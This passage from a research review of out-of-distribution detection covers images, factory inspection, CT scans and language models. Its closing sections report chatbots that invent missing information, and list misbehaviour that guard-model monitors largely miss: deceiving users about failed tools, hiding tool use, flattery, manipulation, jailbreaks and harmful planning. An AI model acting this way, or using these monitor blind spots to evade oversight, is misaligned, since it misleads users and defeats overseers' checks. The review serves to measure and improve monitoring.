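Li and colleagues' data suggest that the effect can be large. They compared 54 networks with nine types of architecture and six pretraining set-ups, using ImageNet-1K as ID and MSP as the score. Among weaker networks, AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with accuracy. From about 75% accuracy upwards, the results were more scattered and pretraining data mattered more. The best transformers and ConvNeXts, a modern kind of convolutional network, had a much higher AUROC than other strong networks with nearly the same accuracy. These transformers and ConvNeXts had been pretrained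 on data that included ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

This is the closest recent evidence on what pretraining does at a fixed accuracy. It shows that pretraining can improve detection with almost no change in ID accuracy, but it is not a controlled experiment because the networks also differ in architecture and size. Part of the improvement may also come from the test classes appearing in the pretraining data, so it might not carry over to other objects.

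A test isn't invalid just because its OOD classes also appear in the pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues define OOD relative to the labelled dataset alone, so a class outside the label set counts as OOD even for a model whose pretraining data covered nearly everything.

Whether the overlap matters depends on how people will use the detector. A wildlife camera that has to ignore passing cars benefits from a network pretrained on images of cars, so the overlap is not a problem there. But a test made of common objects is weak evidence of how well a detector will flag a machine part designed last month or a disease that no one has photographed.

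Pretraining overlap also differs from the flaw Balachandran found in a test whose "OOD" memos were still among the detector's ID examples. Those memos counted as normal, so rejecting them would have been a mistake. A class seen only in pretraining is not among the ID examples, and the detector can use what the network has learned about it. Balachandran later checked 24 standard dataset pairs for the pattern seen in that test. Only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 showed it, which Balachandran attributes to the pair's difficulty, not to an error in its construction.

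### When familiarity hurts

Pretraining on a kind of object does not always make it easier for a network to reject that object as OOD. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) froze ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained linear probes on CIFAR-10. The OOD images came from ImageNet-30, whose 30 kinds of object also appear in ImageNet-1K. The networks had therefore seen many photographs of the same kinds of object, though not these exact ones.

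One network had learned from ImageNet's labels. The other three had used self-supervised methods, which learn from the images alone.

| Pretraining method | ID accuracy (%) | AUROC on CIFAR-100, MSP (%) | AUROC on ImageNet-30, MSP (%) | AUROC on ImageNet-30, nearest neighbour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 90.7 | 88.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| BYOL | 92.2 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| SwAV | 91.9 | 85.0 | 81.1 | 100.0 |
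| MoCo v2 | 90.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 | 100.0 |

The network pretrained with labels and the MoCo v2 network had the same architecture, the same pretraining images and almost the same accuracy, but MSP's AUROC on the familiar objects differed by 26 points between them. BYOL and SwAV were more accurate than the network pretrained with labels but worse at detection. The differences were much smaller on CIFAR-100, whose small, blurry images look unlike the pretraining data.

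Miyai and colleagues think the reason is how each method arranges the features. Training with labels pulls all the images of a class together, so a familiar OOD class forms a compact group, away from the regions that the linear probe assigns to the ID classes. Self-supervised methods don't force a class into one group, so the images of an OOD class are more scattered, and some fall inside the region of an ID class, where the probe labels them confidently.

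Broader pretraining did not solve this problem. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, a vision transformer pretrained on labelled ImageNet-1K images was 80.3% accurate and reached an AUROC of 93.4% on ImageNet-30. CLIP, pretrained on 400 million captioned images, was more accurate at 82.4%, but its AUROC was only 68.0%. OpenCLIP, pretrained on about two billion captioned images, was the most accurate at 83.1%, but its AUROC was only 73.5%.

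The last column of the table suggests that the frozen features held the necessary information but the linear probe did not use it. The perfect scores probably exaggerate this, because the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged from 32 by 32 pixels while the ImageNet pictures kept much more detail, so sharpness alone may have separated them. Barkley and colleagues avoided that shortcut in their small-image tests by shrinking every picture to the same low resolution. But nearest-neighbour distance also helped when the ID images were ordinary photographs from Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, where it raised the MoCo v2 network's AUROC from 85.4% to 96.4% on a similar set of objects.

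How a model is trained also matters on larger tests. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared frozen vision transformers of the same size, with ImageNet-1K as ID. Across four common OOD sets, DINOv2 with nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR@95 of 29.3%. SigCLIP, which was trained on captioned images, had 54.2% with the best of four scoring methods.

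Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K, and detection got worse on three of the four OOD sets. This may be because fine-tuning removes details that don't help separate the ID classes, as Yang, Kar and colleagues found in classifiers trained on a single kind of image. But Fort and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 made OOD images easier to separate, so the effect of fine-tuning depends on the model and the task. A developer who fine-tunes a large pretrained model for accuracy should therefore measure detection before and after.

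## Which ordinary inputs still defeat the best detectors?

The hardest current test of OOD detection on photographs is Fi-ImageNet-1k, which Rozumnyi and colleagues built from 655 images in ImageNet-1K's validation set that show none of the thousand classes. One image shows a tayra, a relative of the weasel from Central and South America, labeled "weasel". Although nobody altered these images to fool a network, the best supervised classifiers and detectors fail to flag almost two-thirds of them as out-of-distribution.

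### Mislabelled images in ImageNet itself

The candidates came from ReImageNet, a project whose annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images. They left 2,597 images without a class, marking 474 as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 as "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues had new annotators examine every one of these. For each image, the annotators had a description written by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and two lists of ImageNet-1K classes that might be confused with it. They worked in three stages:

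1. Two annotators independently judged the image to be OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call it OOD, they had to name the object, and no object from any ImageNet-1K class could be visible in the picture.
2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three reached the same verdict.

Only a quarter of the images qualified as OOD. The benchmark excludes 962 that contained an ImageNet-1K object and 980 that remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had placed outside the thousand classes, 197 showed an object from one of those classes. A benchmark can easily include many ID images if nobody checks each one.

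The 655 images cover 522 kinds of object. Slightly more than half show something closely related to the original label, such as a concert tuba labelled "French horn" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The rest show something less closely related, such as a cloud-filled sky labelled "wool".

As in open-set recognition, the OOD images were collected in the same way as the ID images, so a detector can't rely much on differences in resolution, framing or style, though a few may remain.

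### What did higher accuracy buy?

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on each of eight supervised classifiers. The table shows the lowest FPR@95 for each classifier. The accuracies are higher than those in earlier sections because they are based on ReImageNet's corrected labels, which can list several right answers for one picture.

| Classifier | ID accuracy (%) | Lowest FPR@95 (%) |
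|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.9 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2 | 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.1 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | 89.3 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2-g, linear probe | 89.1 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | 91.5 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B, linear probe | 90.1 | 64.4 |

More accurate classifiers were better at detecting OOD images overall, but detection improved much less than classification. From ResNet-50 to EVA02-L, the share of ID images the network misclassified fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, a drop of 44%. The share of OOD images it accepted fell by only 19%.

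Rozumnyi and colleagues also ran the test on a larger group of 30 classifiers, in which accuracy and FPR@95 had a correlation of −0.61. In a straight-line fit, FPR@95 falls by about 1.5 points for each extra point of accuracy and would still be about 57% at 100% accuracy. That is a long extrapolation, since no classifier in the group was more than 91.5% accurate, but it offers no evidence that eliminating classification errors would also eliminate detection errors.

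Three networks in the larger group had the same accuracy, 89.1%, but their lowest FPR@95 ranged from 68.7% to 77.1%. In another comparison, two transformers that started from CLIP received an extra round of training on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet. This lowered their FPR@95 by an average of 3.4 points and changed their accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

These figures slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of the 21 detectors after seeing the results. The choice of detector can matter a great deal. With DINOv3-7B, the plain Mahalanobis score accepted 93.0% of the OOD images. The winning version rescales the features to length one and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. With only 655 images, differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

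### Supplying the missing names

A vision-language model such as CLIP can compare an image with any text, so it can classify images using only the names of the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of these models without any training on ImageNet-1K. With ordinary scores based on the thousand class names, the models accepted between 71.8% and 87.0% of the OOD images.

A method called NegLabel adds "negative" names for things outside the label set. It measures how similar the picture x is to each name t and computes

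a(x, t) = exp(similarity of x and t / 0.01)

score(x) = Σ a(x, ID names) / [Σ a(x, ID names) + Σ a(x, negative names)]

Suppose a picture of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel", and no other ID name comes close. If the negative names include "tayra", with a similarity of 0.32, its weight is e² ≈ 7.4 times that of "weasel". The score drops to 1 / 8.4, or about 0.12, and the system flags the picture. Without "tayra", the score stays close to 1.

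The results therefore depend on the list used. The table compares several lists, giving the average across all eight models and the result for SigLIP2-g, the best model.

| Negative names | Average FPR@95 (%) | SigLIP2-g, FPR@95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 71.8 |
| 5,000 from WordNet, a general dictionary | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| 500 outlier categories from a language model (EOE) | 70.2 | 64.6 |
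| About 20 lookalikes for each ID class, from GPT-5.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 |
| The lookalikes and the WordNet names | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| The 522 correct names | 13.8 | 6.0 |

No usable combination of model and detector got below 51.2%. The best detection came from one of the less accurate models, SigLIP2-g, which classified only 88.6% of ID images correctly. Every supervised classifier in the previous table except ResNet-50 was more accurate.

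WordNet helped little because NegLabel picks the entries least similar to the ID classes, and those are unlikely to include "tayra". The lookalikes did worse on photographs of plants, which are far from most ImageNet-1K classes. The detector missed 40.4% of these OOD images with the lookalikes and 1.2% with the WordNet names. A developer therefore has to guess in advance whether new objects will resemble the ID classes.

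The last row is an oracle, since no real system would know the correct names beforehand. It also uses only 522 names, with no irrelevant ones to cause mistakes. Even so, it shows that these models can distinguish most of the objects when given the correct names. Li and colleagues' oracle showed a similar gap for image features.

### How typical are these images?

Fi-ImageNet-1k tests detectors on unusually hard OOD images. Each one is in the set because ImageNet's original annotators mistakenly accepted it as an example of the wrong class. An average new object would be easier to detect.

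Mislabelled training images may also contribute to the poor results. ImageNet-1K's training images went through a similar collection process and presumably contain similar mistakes. A network trained on a few tayras labelled "weasel" would have learned to accept tayras. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the vision-language models never trained on those labels and also did badly without negative names.

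The detectors do much better on three older benchmarks, all of which draw their OOD images from outside the validation set. The table again gives the lowest FPR@95 among the 21 detectors.

| OOD set | Number of images | ResNet-50 (%) | DINOv3-7B (%) | EVA02-L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 5,879 | 59.4 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 64.1 | 38.4 | 18.8 |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 73.1 | 51.4 | 33.1 |
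| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 80.2 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

EVA02-L has the best result of the eight supervised classifiers on each of the three older sets. Its accuracy is 6.6 points higher than ResNet-50's. Its FPR@95 is 40 to 45 points lower on those sets but only 15 points lower on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so how much detection improves with the same accuracy gain depends heavily on the test set.

The training recipe may exaggerate the improvement. This ResNet-50 used timm's A1 recipe, from the same series as the A3 recipe that did badly in Krumpl and colleagues' study of 56 ResNet-50s. A ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe might have been a better starting point.

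Pretraining probably explains part of the difference between the two large models. EVA02-L trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of both ImageNet-OOD and SSB-hard, while DINOv3-7B trained on other images without labels. EVA02-L is far ahead on those two sets but nearly level with DINOv3-7B on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k. The models differ in other ways too, but this pattern suggests that EVA02-L's 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD overstates how well it would detect objects that are new to it.

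Some of the remaining errors on older OOD test sets occur because the sets include pictures of ImageNet-1K objects. The NINCO paper took small samples from 11 popular sets and removed every such picture. With EVA02-L, the average of the lowest FPR@95 values fell from 22.6% on the full sets to 12.2% on the cleaned samples. The rate on SSB-hard fell from 33.1% to 24.0%, so it remains difficult after cleaning.

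The best models and detectors make few errors on several far-OOD sets. EVA02-L accepts only 1.2% of iNaturalist's plant photographs and 5.8% of the images in OpenImage-O. After cleaning, it accepts 9.7% of the texture images, down from 21.2%, and 9.2% of the place images, down from 25.3%. On ICONIC-444, the dataset from an industrial sorting machine, Krumpl and colleagues found that GRAM accepted practically none of the ordinary photographs from other datasets and 0.4% of the synthetic images. But these results depend on the choice of model and detector. MSP accepted 57% of the ordinary photographs in the ICONIC-444 test, and the ResNet-50 in Rozumnyi and colleagues' study accepted 31% of the iNaturalist plant photographs.

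### Most alarms are false when new inputs are rare

Return to the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. That share is close to the 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set that Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed as OOD. If the OOD images are as hard as theirs and the system uses the best supervised combination, FPR@95 rises from the earlier 20% to 64.4%, and the results are:

| | Images | Flagged | Accepted |
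|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | about 36 | about 64 |
| ID | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |

Only about 7% of the flagged images are new. Someone checking them would go through about 14 familiar images for every new one, and would never see the 64 new images the detector missed.

A better score would catch more OOD images, but it would not reduce the false alarms at this threshold, because accepting 95% of ID images always means flagging 495. Even if the system caught all 100 OOD images, five out of six alarms would be false. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are OOD and F is the FPR@95,

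share of alarms that are real = p(1 − F) / [p(1 − F) + 0.05(1 − p)]

With F at 64.4%, OOD images would have to make up about 12% of all inputs before half of the alarms were real.

The alternative is a less sensitive threshold. Krumpl and colleagues recommend reporting FPR@99 as well as FPR@95, because a food-sorting plant usually cannot afford to throw away 5% of its good products. Averaged over their near-OOD tests, GRAM, the best of 22 detectors, accepted 35.7% of OOD images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, and 54.6% when it was set to accept 99%. With 100 OOD images among 10,000, moving from 95% to 99% would cut false alarms from 495 to 99 and raise the share of alarms that are correct from 11% to 31%, but the detector would catch only 45 OOD images instead of 64.

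The problem is worse in driving, where a system may have to judge every point in a scene. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduced a dataset of drives recorded with cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), the dataset's anomalies include objects that researchers placed in the car's path, such as a computer monitor, and objects that were already lying on public roads, such as a bucket.

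*Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists results for an ensemble of networks on STU's validation drives. The ensemble had an AUROC of 90.9% but an average precision of only 6.9%. Average precision is the share of flagged points that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds. Anomalies are a tiny part of a street scene, so false alarms from roads and buildings easily outnumber them. The ensemble also found only about 18% of the anomalous objects. Neither problem is apparent from the AUROC alone. The ensemble is a baseline, so a purpose-built method may do better.

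### Defects on a production line

Some industrial detectors accept objects that no person would mistake for the product. Krumpl and colleagues' almond classifier, with GRAM as its detector, accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts at the usual threshold. Blanched peanuts do look like almonds, but the system also accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts.

Factory inspection often uses no classifier, so higher classification accuracy can't help. The detector learns from pictures of flawless products and has to find any defect. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes MVTec AD, for years the standard benchmark, as nearly solved. That dataset covers 15 kinds of objects and textures. Its successor, presented in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025), has eight harder scenarios, with transparent and overlapping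 objects, extremely small defects and changes in lighting.

In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) trained INP-Former on both benchmarks. The method summarises each image as a few typical patterns, or prototypes, rebuilds the image's features from them and flags whatever it cannot rebuild. Its AUROC for telling defective products from flawless ones was 99.7% on MVTec AD and 63.4% on MVTec AD 2. They shrank the test images to 392 by 392 pixels, which may have erased some of the smallest defects.

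Even the best settings for MVTec AD did not carry over to MVTec AD 2. Raising the number of prototypes from one to six improved AUROC on MVTec AD from 98.4% to 99.7% but lowered it on MVTec AD 2 from 65.8% to 63.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the drop could be noise. However, using one prototype also worked better for locating defects in the hidden test images, which only the benchmark's official server can score.

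Other methods do considerably better at locating defects. Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, split each picture into small patches, compute their features with DINOv3 and measure the distance to the nearest patches from flawless products. The benchmark scores the marked pixels by F1, which combines precision (the share of marked pixels that are defective) and recall (the share of defective pixels that are marked):

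F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Product | F1, same lighting as in training (%) | F1, mixed lighting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 88.5 | 86.1 |
| Rice | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| Wall plugs | 26.4 | 18.4 |
| Cans | 11.6 | 0.4 |
| Average of all eight | 57.4 | 54.4 |

The winner of a 2025 competition on the same data averaged 53.8% and 51.4%, while the older methods used as baselines averaged at most 21.8% and 16.7%. Progress has therefore been fast, and changes in lighting now lower the best systems' scores by only a few points on average. Cans are an exception, and some of their defects are barely visible even to people.

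SuperADD found very small flaws in rice and walnuts but often missed thin scratches on metal and a single hair in fruit jelly, so size alone does not determine what it misses. It also had trouble detecting missing things, such as the contents of an empty vial or a piece broken off a wall plug, probably because it evaluates each patch separately, and a patch of empty glass or plain background can look normal on its own.

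### Scans from a different machine

In medicine, an input may be unfamiliar to a model even when the patient is ordinary. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that use CT scans to predict outcomes for patients with head and neck cancer. They split 2,366 patients by scanner settings, trained each model on scans with one range of settings, and tested it on 100 patients from the same range and 100 from another. They trained one model for each combination of four settings and four outcomes, 16 in all.

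The C-index measures the quality of the predictions as the probability that, of two comparable patients, the model assigns the higher risk to the one whose cancer returns or who dies sooner. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The change of settings lowered the C-index in all 16 cases, by 0.001 to 0.299.

Standard detectors could not recognise the changed scans. MSP's average AUROC was between 50% and 55%, depending on the outcome, and the energy score's was between 41% and 45%, worse than chance. Large logits in a classifier usually indicate confidence in a class, but in these models they indicate risk over time, and the unfamiliar scans tended to get larger ones.

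Zhao and colleagues therefore designed HazardDev, a score for this task that adds up how far a patient's predicted risk exceeds the training average at each point in time. It averaged between 56% and 59%. The score also has a drawback, since a patient who really is at high risk will get a high score regardless of the scanner.

More importantly, a shift's detectability is only weakly related to the harm it does. Across the 16 cases, HazardDev's AUROC and the drop in C-index had a Pearson correlation of 0.26 and a Spearman correlation of 0.05. The table shows four of the cases.

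| Predicted outcome | Changed setting | HazardDev AUROC (%) | Drop in C-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the cancer at the original site | Exposure time | 64.6 | 0.046 |
| Spread to distant parts of the body | Exposure time | 64.6 | 0.299 |
| Return of the cancer in nearby tissue | Slice thickness | 52.3 | 0.163 |
| Death | Slice thickness | 54.2 | 0.001 |

With only 16 cases, a Pearson correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The drops are also uncertain, because some outcomes were rare. Only 134 of the 2,366 patients had their cancer return in nearby tissue, so a test group of 100 would include about six such patients. A larger study might find a moderate link between detectability and harm. But an alarm based on HazardDev would treat the shifts in the first two rows alike, although one damaged the predictions more than six times as much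 as the other.

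## Does the same limit appear in language models?

For a language model that sorts text into fixed classes, ID accuracy and OOD inputs mean the same thing as they do for an image classifier. A general chatbot has no fixed classes, and its training data are so broad that it is hard to say what would be unfamiliar to it. For chatbots, researchers have instead measured abilities that resemble OOD detection to different degrees.

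Recognising that a question has no answer is a little like recognising that neither label in a cat-and-dog classifier fits an airplane. Declining to answer an ordinary factual question is closer to failure detection, because a right answer exists but the model can't supply it. Flagging kinds of misbehaviour that a monitor wasn't trained on is the closest of the three to OOD detection. A model could do well at one of these tasks and badly at the others.

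### An accurate text classifier

Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset. Each example is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences come from many kinds of writing, including fiction and transcribed conversations. BART was 96.3% accurate on new examples.

The OOD inputs came from SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, and QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles. The table shows the share of these inputs that BART accepted as familiar.

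| FPR@95 (%) | SNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 95.6 | 82.6 |
| Entropy | 95.7 | 82.7 |
| Energy | 95.0 | 88.3 |
| Maximum logit | 95.0 | 88.4 |

A random score would accept 95% of both ID and OOD inputs, so none of the four scores was of any use on SNLI at this threshold. They did slightly better on QNLI. (Li and colleagues' main text puts the QNLI figures above 92%, but their table of results gives the lower numbers shown here.)

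The SNLI result is not as bad as it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI. The change from fiction to captions is only a covariate shift, which BART should ideally handle. QNLI sets a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, so accepting more than four-fifths of its inputs is a clearer failure. The test covers only scores based on the logits, and Barkley and colleagues had much better results on other text datasets with a feature-based score.

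### Questions without an answer

Suppose a vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight. The chatbot should ask for the weight or explain that it can't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 similar questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked necessary information, as in the dog example. Others rested on a false premise, had no known answer, depended on personal opinion, were unclear, or concerned facts that might have changed since the model's training.

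The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary test problems. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model withheld a definite answer. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, so small differences in recall are unreliable.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but its average recall was about the same.

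Accuracy did not reliably predict how well models recognised unanswerable questions either. Models that answered more mathematics problems correctly were also better at recognising the ones with missing information. But the opposite happened on FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, where a question counted as unanswerable if the answer had changed since the model's training. The more accurate models abstained less, probably because they remembered more old answers and had no sign that these were out of date.

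The clearest evidence comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training improved accuracy but reduced abstention by an average of 24%. Allowing one of the reasoning models, s1.1, to write up to 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning instead of 512 also raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or got worse. When questions lacked necessary information, the models often invented it. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet-50s, where a new training recipe could improve a network's accuracy and worsen its detection.

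The reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, even when the final answer did not. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but don't use it to abstain. Image classifiers have a similar problem when their features contain evidence of a new class but the detector doesn't use it.

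The way developers reward models may explain the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 family of models at successive stages of training. Training on example conversations and human preferences generally improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made abstention worse. This may be because a model gets no reward for abstaining when every training problem has an answer.

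Telling the models when to abstain improved recall with little loss of precision, so part of the problem was their default behaviour. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that instructions would fix the underlying weakness. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers could since have changed what they reward. The results show that models can get better at reasoning without getting better at abstaining, but they are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

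### How often do current models guess?

More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were public. A model can answer each question or decline. The company reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and what it calls the hallucination rate:

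hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The table shows Artificial Analysis' results for version 1.1 from autumn 2026. The GPT-6.2 figures come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), those for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the rest from the results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

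| Model | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | about 57 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the test, at 79%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second, but they have the two highest hallucination rates in the table. Fable 5.2's rate follows from its net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest rates, though it presumably knows far less than the others.

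The rate can also change a lot while accuracy changes little. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on the older questions, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rate can also differ within a single model, as with Gemini 4 Carbon, where it was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a best guess for each of 100 questions, that 70 of the guesses are right, and that its confidence estimates give some indication of which guesses are doubtful. The guesses and confidence estimates are the same in every row below, and only how readily the model answers changes.

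| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Declines the 20 most doubtful | 65 | 15 | 20 | 43 | 50 |
| Declines the 40 most doubtful | 57 | 3 | 40 | 7 | 54 |

Declining more often lowers the rate sharply, but the model also gives fewer right answers. A developer who cared only about accuracy would choose the first row, because a guess can never reduce the number of right answers. Under the net score, a guess with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only if p is above one half.

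The hallucination rate therefore describes a model at a single threshold, much as FPR@95 does, and doesn't measure how well the model separates questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. Declining 40 questions at random would leave 42 right answers and 18 wrong ones, which cuts the rate from 100% to 31% without any such ability. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% could reflect an ability to pick out the questions it would get wrong, a tendency to decline many questions, or both. To distinguish these, one would need to compare models at the same share of questions declined, or calculate an AUROC from their confidence in each answer.

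A high hallucination rate also doesn't necessarily mean many wrong answers. Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of all questions wrong. A model with 40% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 20% would get the same share wrong, because there would be many more questions it should decline. Wrong answers can also come from false information the model has learned and is confident of, rather than from guessing. Even so, the figures are good evidence that the most knowledgeable models still answer questions they should decline.

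### Misbehaviour that a monitor has never seen

Developers often use a separate model, called a guard model, to flag unsafe chatbot conversations. It is a classifier with two classes, safe and unsafe, so it can be accurate on familiar kinds of misbehaviour and still miss new ones.

This is hard to test on commercial guard models because their developers train them on huge collections of known problems. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. They used the excluded kinds as tests in a benchmark called MOOD. In each test, they set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, and measured recall, here the share of unsafe conversations flagged.

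They also combined the guard model with OOD detectors:

combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score

In this formula, a higher score means a more suspicious conversation. One detector was the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal activations for a conversation and those for the safe training conversations. The other was perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar misbehaviour, so they needed no examples of the new kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows results for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model.

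| Recall (%) | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar misbehaviour | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Reasoning that plans harm | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Lying about a failed or missing tool | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
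| Insecure computer code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

At this threshold, the guard model alone classified about 97% of the familiar test conversations correctly but caught almost none of the last three kinds of misbehaviour.

In Feng and colleagues' main result, OOD detectors raised average recall from 39% to 45%, but this average includes familiar kinds of misbehaviour. For the seven new kinds alone, using both detectors raised average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. Much of that gain came from jailbreaks, which are prompts people write to get round a chatbot's safety training. Without jailbreaks, the average rose from 28.9% to 34.1%.

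In one of the tests that the monitors nearly always failed, a user asks for a music playlist, the tool returns an error, and the chatbot says the playlist is ready. Perplexity detects this poorly because only a few words are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. Perplexity helped more with flattery because flattery affects many more words.

The Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness. In a guard model built on the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Several new kinds of conversation also fell near this line, and the distance added little for them. Feng and colleagues think that the guard model's activations can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training data. If so, the guard model is like the cat-and-dog classifier that never needed to learn about straight edges.

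Flagging unfamiliar conversations also causes false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding the Mahalanobis distance made it flag 98.4%, even though the translation was only a covariate shift. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced false alarms to 7.6% with no loss of average recall. This is an easy fix for a change the developer knows about, but every new harmless change may need its own examples.

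### Do larger monitors do better?

Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with six language models of different sizes. The table gives recall with both OOD detectors. The last column is the average over the seven new kinds of misbehaviour.

| Model | Familiar misbehaviour (%) | New kinds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.2 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.8 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.7 | 27.4 |
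| Gemma 2 9B | 91.1 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6 | 33.3 |

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were better at both tasks. With OOD detectors added, the smallest model did at least as well on average as a guard model 20 times its size without them. But even the largest Qwen2.5 model caught less than 1% of the three hardest kinds.

Gemma 2 27B had the highest recall of all six models on familiar misbehaviour, but on new kinds it was about 6 points behind the 9B version. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 27B model needed different training settings, since they had used the same ones for every size. If so, the problem did not show up in its score on familiar misbehaviour.

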